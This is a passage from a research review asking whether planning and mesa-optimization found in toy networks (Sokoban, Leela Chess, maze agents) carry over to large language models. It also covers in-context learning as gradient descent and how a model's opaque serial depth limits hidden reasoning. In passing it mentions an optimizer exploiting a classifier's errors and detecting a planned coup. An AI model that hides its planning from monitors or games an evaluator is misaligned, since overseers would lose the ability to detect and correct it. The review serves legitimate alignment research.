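The Sokoban experiments are the best support for the premise that ordinary training can produce planning without a built-in planner. Bush and colleagues connected them to DeepSeek-R1, a language model that learned to reason mainly through reinforcement learning. It sometimes stops to correct a mistake in its written reasoning, much as the Sokoban network revises a bad route. Taufeeque and colleagues compared their network, which learned to walk in loops to gain computing time, with language models, which have improved by using more computation before they answer.

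Recent training, such as DeepSeek-V4's, combines the varied problems and delayed rewards that the argument requires. But the Sokoban network revises its plan in its activations, while DeepSeek-R1's corrections appear in text, so their similar behavior may not come from a similar mechanism.

The researchers who built the toy systems mostly claim less than the full argument needs. *Pacing Outside the Box* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) calls its study "an important first step" toward detecting mesa-optimizers automatically, understanding their goals and changing them. The forum version says there had been very little experimental work on mesa-optimizers, partly because researchers had no clear example to study. It offers the network as a model organism, a term borrowed from biology for a species, such as the fruit fly, that is convenient to study in place of others. A later talk,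 *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues), gives the research objective as telling reliably whether a network is an optimizer and what its true goal is.

The boldest claim comes from Taufeeque and colleagues, who answer "in the affirmative" in *Path Channels* the question of whether mesa-optimizers that act in an environment exist. But they say that whether modern AI agents internally optimize a goal "is unresolved". Bush and colleagues write that whether "a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment remains unanswered". In their poster *Structured Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues hoped that small models would help to develop techniques for investigating large ones. The team's later proposal, *Understanding Search and Goal Representations in Transformers*, acknowledges that applying such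 methods to large language models "is challenging".

The experiments therefore show that training can produce planning. The claim that it probably has in frontier models rests on the argument from generalization, which is plausible for problems that heuristics handle badly. The argument is weaker for a language model that can get most of the benefit from heuristics learned from human text, or that can search in the text it writes.

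## The case that they do not carry over

A skeptic can accept all the findings about the Sokoban networks and still expect a large language model to work differently. In the strongest version of this view, training can produce a planner, but puzzles are the special case in which it does, and training to predict text mostly rewards something other than planning.

### Search uses up computation

Hubinger and colleagues expected training to favor search partly because a search program can be much shorter than the list of answers it replaces. Vendrov (2022), in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, objected that this reasoning accounts for a program's length but not for the computation needed to run it. Bogosort, for example, shuffles a list at random until it happens to be in order. It is probably one of the shortest sorting programs possible, but it is far too slow to use on a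 long list.

Programmers like short programs because their time is scarce, but training is limited by the size of the network. Developers fix that size in advance, so each forward pass has a set amount of computation and memory, and training adjusts the weights to get the best results within those limits. Any computation or memory used to compare candidates can't be used to produce one good candidate directly.

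The formula from Hubinger and colleagues leaves this cost out. To include it, keep $N$ for the kinds of situation, $P$ for the training budget and $f(x)$ for the cost of building in $x$ units of search, and let $c(x)$ be the performance lost because that search takes computation away from heuristics. Training then does best by maximizing

$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x - c(x),$$

and an extra unit of search is worthwhile only if

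$$\frac{f'(x)}{N} + c'(x) < 1.$$

More varied training data raises $N$, which shrinks the first term but does not change the second. If each unit of search displaces more than one unit of useful heuristics, search will not be worthwhile however varied the data is.

Vendrov also made an exception for domains with few regularities to exploit, such as randomized mazes that a reinforcement learning agent must solve. The agent has few shortcuts to give up, so $c'(x)$ is close to zero and training may well select for search. Computer-generated Sokoban levels are similar, so a planner in a Sokoban network is roughly what his argument predicts.

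The argument is weaker against small amounts of search. Suppose a network can propose plans whose quality follows a bell curve, and can score them perfectly. The best of 10 plans will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations better than a typical one, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. A hundred times as much computation therefore roughly doubles the gain. This is a good reason to doubt that a forward pass compares thousands of plans, but the first few comparisons take little computation and are useful. A commenter on Vendrov's essay expected something like this, with a network learning many heuristics and using them to search more efficiently. Vendrov agreed that search is a matter of degree, but wouldn't call a network very "search-like" if its few comparisons contributed only a small part of the result.

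Much of the discussion under the essay was about this definition. Vendrov defined search by how many candidates a process evaluates, so a person who weighs a few dozen possibilities is barely searching by his definition. johnswentworth's general-purpose search does not require many candidates. Another commenter replied that the absence of search in Vendrov's narrow sense would not matter much for alignment. Vendrov also excluded control, in which a system compares the current state with a desired one and acts on the difference, as a thermostat does, and he thought training might well select for control. His argument therefore gives a reason to expect that models evaluate few candidates per forward pass, which is a much weaker claim than that they do not plan.

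### Researchers chose tasks where search pays

Researchers study mazes and Sokoban because good play there seems to require planning. NicholasKees and janus recommended training transformers on "searchy" data for this reason. But if skeptics and believers both expect a planner in such a network, finding one does little to settle their disagreement about frontier models. If the skeptics had given it an 80% chance and the believers 95%, the discovery would shift the odds between the two views by a factor of only $0.95/0.80 \approx 1.19$.

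Researchers can also be selective about the inputs they study within a task. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner (2024) described experiments on Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess network. He and his colleagues used only 2.5% of a collection of chess puzzles, which are already unusual positions. He had the impression that the look-ahead mechanisms were much less common in random positions. He also pointed out that much of Leela's strength comes from very good decisions in ordinary positions, which add up over a game. If most text is like an ordinary chess position, look-ahead in a language model could be real but rare.

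I'd expect rare look-ahead to matter more than its frequency suggests, though, because the safety concern is mainly about hard and unfamiliar problems.

Jenner accepted that the tactically complex positions may be the most interesting. Frontier models learn from rewards as well as text, so this argument applies most strongly to a model that has only been pretrained.

### Has anyone found an objective that can be swapped?

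A skeptic can argue that toy networks contain no separate objective that researchers could read or replace, only machinery for one task.

Jenner largely took this view of his own project. He called the results scientifically interesting but "only mildly useful for AI safety". He had never expected to find a compact representation of the objective. His team did not look for retargetable search in Leela, but he thought it "quite unlikely" to exist there. Leela could search using chess-specific heuristics without representing the aim of winning anywhere. In an interview, *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead* (Filan, 2024), he added that chess had given unusually clean results and that planning inside a language model might look "pretty different".

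The Sokoban network fits this description too, since attempts to redirect it to a different target mostly failed.

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network trained to reach a piece of cheese that was always near the top right corner of the maze. In new mazes, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Predictions based on three distances, including the number of steps to the cheese, were right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese.

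Eleven of the 128 channels about halfway through this network tracked the cheese. Setting just one of the 32,768 activations at that stage, in one of these channels, often sent the agent to the matching part of the maze. The edit worked less well for places far from the route to the top right corner, and moving the actual cheese worked better than any edit. Mini and colleagues concluded that the network has several context-dependent goals and represents them redundantly. Their edits changed where the cheese seemed to be but did not give the agent a new kind of thing to pursue, and the study does not establish whether the network compares routes at all.

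The best evidence for a changeable objective comes from a language model. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B, a mid-size coding model, lists of two to four small programming tasks. They identified 122 attention heads, the units that bring in information from earlier tokens, whose combined output represents the next task. This output indicated the task several tokens before the model began writing the relevant code. When they copied the output into the model as it processed a program in another language, the model carried out the same task there in up to 96% of cases.

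Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that the model repeatedly rereads the task list, compares it with the code written so far and works on whatever remains, rather than storing this goal. To test this, they changed what a wider set of 250 heads read from the list. The model then wrote code for the substituted task about 94% of the time. Changing the heads' record of which tasks were finished had the predicted effect in about 57% of cases, compared with about 3% for the same edit to random heads.

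The coding model is a pretrained transformer with an explicit goal that researchers can swap. It is not yet a mesa-optimizer, because the prompt listed the steps, so it did not need to compare plans. Models of this size also did not reliably keep pursuing a goal when they met an obstacle, which is where search would be most useful. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that probes could read a rough map, the goal's location and multi-step plans from a language model moving around a grid. But probes alone do not show that the model uses any of these. The Sokoban network has competing plans but no clearly separate goal, so neither it nor the coding model has been shown to combine search with a separate goal.

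Belrose and Pope give a reason to expect this pattern in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). A general engine that can take any goal has to keep information irrelevant to its current goal, and it can't specialize in the problems it usually meets. They also doubt that an inner objective would tell us much about behavior. In their thought experiment, a hospital system asks a language model for many operation plans and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. With enough plans to choose from, they expect the system to exploit the classifier's errors, perhaps by telling staff to clean the operating room forever and never operate, but they don't expect it to blackmail the hospital. The example covers only one design, and the failure they expect would still leave patients untreated.

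### When heuristics and search blend

Rubi Hudson's essay *Searching for Searching for Search* questions whether distinguishing search from heuristics is useful for neural networks. Even a thermostat could count as searching over two options, "up" and "down". A forward pass has a limited number of steps, so a network can only approximate an open-ended search, using heuristics for each part. Hudson tried to write a definition covering every kind of search and judged the result too broad to be useful. Many of the processes it covered would not have a consistent objective, so finding such a process in a model might not reveal what the model is aiming at.

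Hudson suggested looking instead for smaller steps, such as generating, eliminating, comparing or merging options. This can work, since Taufeeque and colleagues isolated the parts of the Sokoban network that generate, eliminate and compare routes. A large language model may be much harder to analyze, but mixing heuristics with search does not by itself make analysis impossible.

In a discussion under Jenner's post, a commenter suspected that Leela recognizes patterns several moves long. A network could learn that a certain knight sacrifice usually works against a cornered king, along with a list of exceptions, and it would then depend on the same squares as a network that looks ahead. Jenner saw a continuum between recognizing patterns and looking ahead. A network might learn a rule for one checkmate, for all checkmates by a rook, or for trapping any valuable piece, and he guessed that Leela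 was somewhere in the middle.

The commenter proposed training a network both to choose moves and to predict forced checkmates, while leaving one tactical pattern out of the checkmate examples. A network that looks ahead could still find those checkmates by following its own predicted moves, whereas one that relies on patterns would have no example to draw on. The commenter expected the trained network to fail on the omitted pattern. Jenner expected it to succeed if the pattern was narrow and was unsure about a broad one.

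If there is no useful line between heuristics and search, the skeptic's claim that language models use heuristics instead of search is also unclear.

### Planning without an explicit objective

A fast response can involve look-ahead. Training can amortize a search, meaning that a network learns to produce directly the answers a slower search would have found. The network that proposes moves in the game-playing system AlphaZero learned this way, and Vendrov was unsure whether to say that it searches. Leela can also choose a move in one forward pass, yet it represents later moves and uses them. *Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior of Chess Neural Networks* (2025) reports that Leela processes information up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one sequence. Evidence that a language model relies on learned shortcuts would therefore not rule out planning.

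Planning can also go wrong without a goal slot. The maze agent's goals were scattered and depended on context, yet it could still travel competently to an empty corner. A commenter told Jenner that if his methods worked on future models, researchers could detect a planned coup by looking for the later actions that explain a model's current ones, whether or not the model represented its objective explicitly. Jenner agreed that explicit objectives might matter less than he had suggested, but he doubted that the methods would transfer easily, since chess has simple rules and stronger chess programs can supply the correct reason for a move. His results could not have shown whether Leela was trying to win or pursuing something that usually goes along with winning.

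The skeptic's view would be hard to defend if a large language model, answering without written reasoning, represented an option it then rejected, and switched to that option when researchers lowered the value of its first choice. Jenner informally tried a related test on a few chess positions with two routes to checkmate. Leela's evaluation stayed high when either route was blocked and dropped when both were. Similar evidence from a language model would be strongest if the same components were responsible across unrelated tasks, such as scheduling and debugging, and if the model found a new way around an obstacle when its goal was replaced. Look-ahead along a single line would count against the claim that language models never plan, but it would not settle whether they have the general search that Hubinger and colleagues worried about.

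## The case that some kinds of conclusion carry over and others do not

On the third view, whether the Sokoban findings carry over depends on the kind of conclusion drawn from them, because each kind needs different evidence before it can apply to another model. In an early essay on reverse-engineering neural networks, Chris Olah and colleagues (2020) described a possible world where "some lessons transfer between models but others need to be learned from scratch" (quoted in Trott, 2025, *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*).

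| Conclusion | Example from learned search | What would justify applying it to another model |
|---|---|---|
| Search can arise at all | Rewards alone produced a planner in a Sokoban network. | One confirmed case in a model with a similar architecture and similar training |
| Which algorithm the model learned | The Sokoban network grows routes from boxes and targets until they meet. | The same steps in the second model, where changing them has the predicted effects |
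| Which training conditions produce search | Varied problems with delayed reward favor planning. | The same change in training shifts both kinds of model in the same direction |
| How common search is | Leela seems to look ahead less in random chess positions than in selected puzzles. | A random sample of the second model's ordinary inputs |
| Which methods detect search | Editing activations along a probe's direction redirects boxes. | The method works on a model of the second kind whose procedure researchers already know, and raises no false alarm on one that does not search |

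The first conclusion carries over most easily because it is so weak. Conclusions about how often a network looks ahead are the hardest to carry over, because for a language model that depends on the text it handles, which no number of Sokoban levels can show.

The algorithm a network learns is especially likely to change with its architecture. For example, extending a route one square at a time suits a network built on a grid, which a language model is not. But the argument that training on varied problems makes networks more likely to learn general procedures is about training conditions, so it could be right even if every network learned a different procedure.

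### When two models contain the same mechanism

To test whether an algorithm carries over, researchers first have to decide what counts as the same algorithm. Trott, a cognitive scientist, proposes five axes along which parts of two models can correspond. Parts correspond functionally if they do the same job, positionally if they sit at a similar depth, and developmentally if they appear at a similar point in training. They correspond relationally if they connect to other parts of their models in similar ways, and configurationally if they occupy a similar region in the space of possible weights. Only the functional match is strictly necessary, but the others strengthen the case that the mechanism is the same.

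Trott also suggests that the mechanisms most likely to recur are those that work directly on the units the model processes (tokens, for a language model) and clearly help with the training objective. His main example is the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts whatever followed it. If a story has mentioned "Captain Nemo" and the word "Captain" comes up again, an induction head raises the predicted probability of "Nemo".

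To test the framework, Trott chose something even simpler: 1-back attention heads, which attend to the token just before the current one. He compared 36 models from Pythia, a family of language models released for research. They came in four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine random seeds (sets of starting weights) for each size, and they all trained on the same data. At 16 points in training, he gave them sentences from ten stories and scored each head $h$ by

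$$R_h = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n} A_h(i,\,i-1),$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens in the sentence and $A_h(i, i-1)$ is the share of its attention that the head gives to the previous token. A head that always looks exactly one token back scores 1.

In models of all four sizes, strong 1-back attention appeared after roughly 1,000 training steps, or about two billion tokens. A single curve fitted to the best head's score in every model explained 95% of the variation. Larger models developed these heads slightly earlier and reached higher scores. The layer in which the heads formed was less predictable. Even among the 14-million-parameter models, they tended to form in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others.

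This was close to the easiest possible test, as Trott acknowledges. The models differed only in size and starting weights, and he measured where the heads attend, not what the models use them for. Attending to the previous token also helps predict almost any text. Planning is less directly linked to next-token prediction, so this result gives little reason to expect planners to be as regular.

### A circuit that predicted behavior elsewhere

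Researchers have had some success carrying over a whole algorithm. In 2022, Wang and colleagues described a circuit, a group of components that together perform a task, in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. The circuit completes sentences such as "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave a ring to". Some attention heads detect that "Tom" appears twice, others suppress attention to the repeated name, and "mover" heads copy the remaining name, "Anna".

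Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, found the same steps in the larger GPT-2 Medium, but one component behaved differently. Some heads in GPT-2 Small lower the scores of all the names, perhaps to hedge the prediction, whereas the corresponding head in GPT-2 Medium lowers only the score of the repeated name.

They then gave GPT-2 Medium a seemingly unrelated task. The prompt describes three colored objects and asks for the color of one. The model always answered with one of the three colors but was right only 49.6% of the time. Of the 32 most important heads for this task, 25 were also among the most important for the name task. The suppressing heads were active too, but they spread their signal over several colors without singling out the wrong ones.

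Merullo and colleagues used the name circuit to find a way to fix this. They adjusted four heads so that the suppressing part behaved as it does in the name task, and accuracy rose to 93.7%. Later heads also changed as the name circuit predicted. This was a proof of concept, not a practical repair, but it meets the table's standard for an algorithm because an account from one model predicted the effect of an intervention in another. However, the two models are closely related, with the same basic architecture and training objective.

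### Gradient descent inside small transformers

Researchers have already tried to carry another finding, about in-context learning, over from toy networks to large language models. In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. For example, a model that has read a few film reviews labeled "positive" or "negative" can label the next one.

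von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, proposed that transformers do this by running a small training procedure inside the forward pass. Gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, measures a model's errors on some examples and nudges its weights in the direction that reduces them. For a linear model $y = Wx$ and $N$ examples, one step changes the weights by

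$$\Delta W = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(y_i - Wx_i)\,x_i^{T},$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step.

An attention layer can make the same prediction as a step of gradient descent without changing any weights. Suppose $W$ starts at 0, $\eta$ is 0.4, and the prompt contains two examples, input 1 with answer 2 and input 2 with answer 4. One step of gradient descent gives $\Delta W = 0.2 \times (2 \times 1 + 4 \times 2) = 2$, so the updated model predicts 6 for a new input of 3. Attention can instead multiply the new input by each example's input, which gives 3 and 6, and use these to weight the answers. The total is $3 \times 2 + 6 \times 4 = 30$, and scaling it by 0.2 again gives 6. The match is exact only for linear attention, which leaves out the softmax that turns attention weights into shares adding up to 1.

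When von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on a constant supply of new regression problems, it learned this solution on its own. Its weights came to match their hand-built ones, apart from rescalings that make no difference. Blending the two sets of weights also left the error unchanged, even on inputs of a different scale from those in training. Evidence for a learned algorithm is rarely stronger than this.

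They called such transformers mesa-optimizers because the forward pass reduces an error that the network itself constructs from the prompt. Gradient descent improves a single candidate without comparing alternatives, so this is not learned search. They also hypothesized that language models learn in context through similar mechanisms, but expected their results on linear attention to explain only part of a complex process.

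Unlike language models, these transformers had trained directly on regression problems laid out as examples. So had those in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (2022), which was written in parallel. In a follow-up, *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023), von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues instead trained transformers to predict the next item in sequences of numbers, with each sequence generated by its own random rule. This is closer to how language models learn.

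A single linear layer again learned one step of gradient descent almost exactly. The evidence was less direct for seven-layer transformers with ordinary attention. Probes could read the coming item more accurately from later layers, and the transformers' error fell with longer context almost exactly as it did for seven steps of a theoretical optimizer. This match is more impressive because the researchers had tuned the optimizer for its own best performance, not to imitate the transformer. But different algorithms can have similar error curves, so matching curves are weaker evidence than matching weights.

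After this training, the transformers could also solve regression problems given as examples, a format they had never trained on. Their error rose briefly before falling, as also happens in language models. In a workshop version of the paper, von Oswald and colleagues suggested that mesa-optimization might underlie in-context learning in large language models. In the full paper, they said it still needed more work outside controlled settings.

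### Tests on pretrained language models

*Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) distinguishes two hypotheses. The first is that, for a given task, some set of transformer weights performs gradient descent in context. The second is that pretraining on natural text produces weights that do this for any well-defined task. The regression studies support the first hypothesis, which does not imply the second.

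One study compared in-context learning with fine-tuning, mainly on LLaMA-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters. The researchers gave the model up to eight examples in its prompt, and separately fine-tuned it on the same examples, which means training it further with gradient descent. The two methods produced different accuracies and different rankings of likely next tokens. On a news classification task, fine-tuning on eight examples gave 42% accuracy. It took 512 examples to reach 69%, roughly what in-context learning achieved with only a few.

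Reordering the examples in a prompt also changed LLaMA's predictions considerably, whereas order makes no difference to gradient descent on a whole batch, which averages over the examples. Variants of gradient descent that do depend on order were still less sensitive to it than in-context learning was. In-context learning is therefore not exactly equivalent to any of these procedures, but it could still be a rough approximation to gradient descent, since such an approximation could depend on order.

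Another of Shen and colleagues' arguments is less convincing. In the hand-built construction, more than 99.99% of the entries in two of the weight matrices would be zero at LLaMA's size, and LLaMA's are far less sparse. But von Oswald and colleagues had noted that only the products of certain matrices need to match the construction, and two dense matrices can have a sparse product. Shen and colleagues also couldn't check every part of the model for a small inner model that it might be updating, so they tried two plausible locations. They concluded that the equivalence "remains an open hypothesis".

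The best evidence that in-context learning is equivalent to gradient descent in real language models had come from Dai and colleagues, who reported that in-context learning and fine-tuning change a model's activations in similar ways. *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison on a model with 1.3 billion parameters and used the same network with random, untrained weights as a control. The untrained network can't learn in context, but on a measure of how similarly the two procedures shift the outputs of attention layers, it scored at least as high as the trained model on four of five datasets. On a second measure, based on attention weights, the trained model scored higher on three of the five.

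Deutch and colleagues also pointed out that gradient descent adjusts each layer using information from later ones, which a forward pass cannot do. A version of gradient descent without this information resembled in-context learning more closely, raising the average score on the first measure from 0.10 to 0.17, where 1 would be a perfect match. They took this as a hint that some weaker correspondence might hold. They specified that they were challenging the claim that a language model in effect fine-tunes itself. The regression studies make a different claim, about gradient descent on a much smaller model inside the transformer.

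### Where the dispute stands

More recent experiments also count against the idea that language models fine-tune themselves when they learn in context. *IA2* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2025) compared in-context learning with fine-tuning in Qwen3 and Llama-3.2 models of one to four billion parameters. The two methods produced fairly similar activations in the first and last layers but quite different ones in the middle. Fine-tuning also worked better when the model was first trained to reproduce its own in-context activations. With four examples of a sentiment task, this extra step raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 65% to 90%.

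Even for regression, there is evidence against the narrower claim. *Re-examining learning linear functions in context* (2024) reports that transformers trained on linear functions did well on data like their training data but never robustly learned the form $f(x) = ax + b$. In *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (2024), researchers altered the examples to push a transformer toward a wrong answer. If the transformer were doing ordinary least squares, the standard method for fitting a line, the same alterations should mislead that method equally. Instead, their predictions differed more as the target answer became more unusual. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) distinguishes two reasons why results from simplified models may not apply to standard transformers: the architecture may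 be unable to express the algorithm precisely, or training may fail to find it.

Direct evidence also supports a different mechanism. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) disabled attention heads in 12 language models. Learning from a few examples, especially in larger models, depended mostly on function-vector heads, which compute a compact representation of the task. Many of these heads began as induction heads and changed later in training. A model could therefore recognize a task it knows from pretraining without fitting anything to the examples, although the experiment does not rule out fitting.

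One recent result looks like a revival of the original claim. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved that adding context to a prompt has exactly the same effect on a transformer block's output as a certain small change to the weights of its feed-forward layer. As the context grows, these changes form a sequence that they can write as gradient descent. But as they point out, this form is a matter of algebra. For any sequence of updates $W_{i+1} = W_i + G_i$, one can choose the loss

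$$L_i(W) = -\frac{1}{h}\,\mathrm{trace}(G_i^{T}W),$$

and a gradient step of size $h$ on that loss then produces exactly the update $G_i$. The result holds for any prompt and even for untrained weights, so it cannot show that a model has learned to optimize anything. To show that, researchers would need to find a loss that the model consistently reduces across prompts and that relates to the task. Dherin and colleagues derive such a loss only for linear attention with specially chosen weights.

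Von Oswald and colleagues suggested a further test in 2023. If transformers solve least-squares problems internally, giving them a layer designed for this should improve them. The layer helped on synthetic sequences, but the comparison in *MesaNet* (2025) shows no clear advantage in language models. On one group of four benchmarks, a model built from such layers averaged 40.6, compared with 42.2 for an ordinary transformer.

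There is strong evidence against the claim that language models learn in context by fine-tuning themselves. Some part of a language model may still run gradient descent on a small inner model, but the evidence for this comes from toy transformers.

### Which part carried over

The conclusion about training conditions has held up best. The 2023 experiments showed that next-token prediction on varied sequences is enough to produce in-context learning, without training on worked examples. *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues, 2025) argues that this should happen in general. If each training sequence comes from one of many sources, the early tokens help to identify the source, so a model that predicts well has to adapt to its context. The argument does not depend on which algorithm the model uses.

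One component of the algorithm also appears in both settings. In the number-sequence transformers, the first layer joined each item to the one before it, which gave later layers input-answer pairs to learn from. Induction circuits in language models begin with the same step, and Trott's 1-back heads have the attention pattern it requires. The later layers, which were thought to run the gradient descent, have no confirmed counterpart in language models.

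By analogy, a frontier language model might contain a planner that works nothing like the Sokoban network's. The simple pieces that help with its training objective would be the most likely to match, and failing to find path channels would be only weak evidence that the model does not plan. This analogy rests on one precedent, however, and in the GPT-2 name circuit nearly the whole algorithm carried over. The GPT-2 models differed mainly in size, whereas the regression transformers differed from language models in their data and often in their architecture and training objective.

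Dai and colleagues' comparison seemed to show gradient descent in a real language model until Deutch and colleagues ran it on an untrained network and got similar results. A plan probe that works on Sokoban likewise needs to be tested on an untrained language model before its results on a trained one count as evidence of planning.

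## Recurrence and fixed depth

The Sokoban network builds its plan by running the same three layers many times, while a standard language model sends each token once through a stack of different layers. This difference could stop the findings from carrying over. If planning requires repetition, a language model may be unable to plan without writing out intermediate steps.

### Counting the steps

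The Sokoban network runs its three layers three times per move, for a total of nine layer applications. Its state, at least 9,600 numbers, carries over to the next move, so a 30-move level allows 270 layer applications, each building on the one before.

Kimi K3 applies 93 layers in sequence for each token, more than the Sokoban network applies for each move. Even the six thinking steps that helped the Sokoban network amount to only 54 layer applications. But a language model starts again at the bottom layer for each new token, carrying forward only the token it has just written and its cached activations.

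The cache does not lengthen the chain of sequential computation. For a new token, layer 51 can read what layer 50 computed for earlier tokens, but layers 1 to 50 cannot. Only the generated token passes from the last layer back to the first, and it carries little information, at most 17 bits for a vocabulary of 131,072.

Layers are a rough unit, since one layer can do much more than another. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) instead counts elementary operations on one or two numbers. It defines opaque serial depth as the longest chain of these operations between two points that people can read, such as one written token and the next. Adding four numbers takes a chain of two operations, because a network can add both pairs at once and then add the results, and adding 1,024 numbers takes a chain of ten. For Google's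 Gemma 3 models, the paper's upper bounds range from 4,490 operations for the 1-billion-parameter version to 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter version.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, use slightly different elementary operations. For a standard transformer with $L$ layers, a list of $d$ numbers per token and a context of $S$ tokens, they give the approximation

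$$\text{depth} \approx L\,\left(4\lceil\log_2 d\rceil + \lceil\log_2 S\rceil + 17\right).$$

With 60 layers, 4,096 numbers per token and a context of 131,072 tokens, the depth is $60 \times (48 + 17 + 17) = 4{,}920$ operations. Doubling the number of layers doubles the depth, but doubling the context adds only 60 operations. Sheffield and colleagues found that depth has grown slowly in open-weight models, and that none of those that reason in text has a depth above 17,000 operations. Kimi K3 is unusually deep for its number of layers because some of them maintain a running memory that each new token updates. This makes it slightly closer to a recurrent network than a standard transformer is.

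### What a fixed stack cannot compute

Complexity theory gives a more formal reason to doubt that language models can plan in their activations. Under standard assumptions about numerical precision, a transformer with a fixed number of layers and no intermediate text can compute only functions in a class called TC0. A function is in TC0 if circuits of one fixed depth can compute it for inputs of every length, with circuit size growing no faster than a polynomial in that length. Each gate can check whether at least a certain number of its inputs are on, so the circuits can combine a lot of information at once, but they get no extra steps for longer inputs.

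For example, suppose a ball is under one of five cups, and the prompt lists swaps such as "1 and 4, then 2 and 5". A person can follow the ball by reading the list in order. If a widely believed conjecture is true, no function in TC0 gives the right answer for lists of every length, so no transformer with a fixed number of layers does either.

Planning can be harder still. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite a 1987 result by Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis about Markov decision processes, in which each action earns a reward and leads to new states with known probabilities. Under similar conjectures, circuits can't solve all such problems even if their depth grows with the logarithm of the input length. Brown-Cohen and colleagues infer that a network of limited depth would struggle to do much planning in one forward pass.

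But these results concern problems that grow without limit. A network can combine neighboring swaps into a single rearrangement instead of processing them one at a time, so 32 swaps become 16 rearrangements, then eight, four, two and one. That takes five rounds, and ten rounds are enough for 1,024 swaps. A network with a fixed number of layers must fail on some longer list, but a deep one could handle any list that fits in a real prompt.

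Fixed depth limits how many dependent steps a network can compute, not how many alternatives it can consider in parallel. Picking the best of 1,024 plans that already have scores takes ten rounds of parallel pairwise comparisons. Fixed depth therefore leaves room for a broad search over short plans, but it much more tightly limits following one plan through a long sequence of steps that can't be grouped into parallel rounds. The chess network Leela looks ahead even though it has a fixed number of layers.

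### Merging paths

The theory shows which computations fit into a transformer but not which ones training will find. Saparov and colleagues studied this using graphs in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*. They gave small transformers a start, a goal, and a randomly ordered list of one-way connections between numbered points. The model had to name the next point on a route to the goal. In one example, point 8 leads to both 3 and 4, 3 leads to 6, and 4 leads to 1. To get from 8 to 6, the model should answer 3, but finding that answer requires checking where 3 and 4 lead.

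At each layer, a model that has learned the task expands each point's set of reachable points. It finds a point at the edge of the set and adds the points already found to be reachable from it. Suppose eight points form a single path running in order from 1 to 8, and the first layer reads the individual connections. If each merge uses the largest available sets, the sets grow as follows.

| After layer | Reachable from 1 | Reachable from 3 | Reachable from 5 | Most steps covered |
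|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–2 | 3–4 | 5–6 | 1 |
| 2 | 1–3 | 3–5 | 5–7 | 2 |
| 3 | 1–5 | 3–7 | 5–8 | 4 |
| 4 | 1–8 | 3–8 | 5–8 | 7 |

At layer 4, the set for point 1 grows by three points at once, because the set for point 5 already contains them. Three merges cover seven steps. A method that extended the path from one end by one step per layer would have reached only point 5.

Suppose that point 1 also leads to a ninth point, which is a dead end. To choose a direction, the model can check whether the goal, 8, is in the set for point 2 or the set for point 9. This fits the definition of search, since the model considers two options and selects one. But it computes what is reachable from each point at the same time, including many points that turn out not to matter, and never tries a route and turns back.

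To identify this algorithm, Saparov and colleagues changed individual attention weights to see which affected the answer. They then altered parts of the input to see what each of those weights depended on. For the model with the best training data, the reconstructed computation matched the merging algorithm on 92% to 99% of graphs, depending on how far ahead the model had to look. For a network with random weights, it matched on at most 5%.

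The learned version does not match the table exactly. Only about 70% to 86% of the merges used the largest sets available. A model trained on problems requiring up to 12 steps of look-ahead scored 96% at 14 steps but only 53% at 17. It had enough layers to look further ahead but had not learned to use them fully.

### An algorithm that fits but is hard to learn

The training data largely determined whether a model learned to search. In randomly generated graphs, the goal is usually easy to find by looking one or two steps ahead. A six-layer model trained on 883 million examples from such graphs was right 93% of the time when it had to look four steps ahead, but 26% when it had to look five. Saparov and colleagues then built graphs in which every distance was equally common and shortcuts did not help. Trained on these graphs, the same architecture was right at least 96% of the time at every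 distance up to 20.

Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer models on graphs with up to about 50 points, using 14 sets of starting weights for each graph size. As the graphs grew, the share of models that learned the task fell almost to zero. Eight layers are enough in principle, because a path through 50 points has at most 49 steps and six merges can cover 64. The models therefore failed because training didn't find the algorithm, not because they had too few layers to run it.

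Adding parameters did not solve this. On graphs with up to 31 points, Saparov and colleagues compared models with between 0.9 million and 60.4 million parameters, enlarging them by adding width, not layers. The larger models reached a partial solution sooner, but size had no clear relationship to the amount of training needed to reach the full one. Letting a model write out its search made the task easier to learn, but models still struggled as the graphs grew.

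Phrasing the connections as sentences, such as "If Alex is a wumpus, then Alex is a vumpus", led to similar difficulties. Saparov and colleagues suggest that much larger models, different training or looped transformers might do better.

### Trees, mazes and grids

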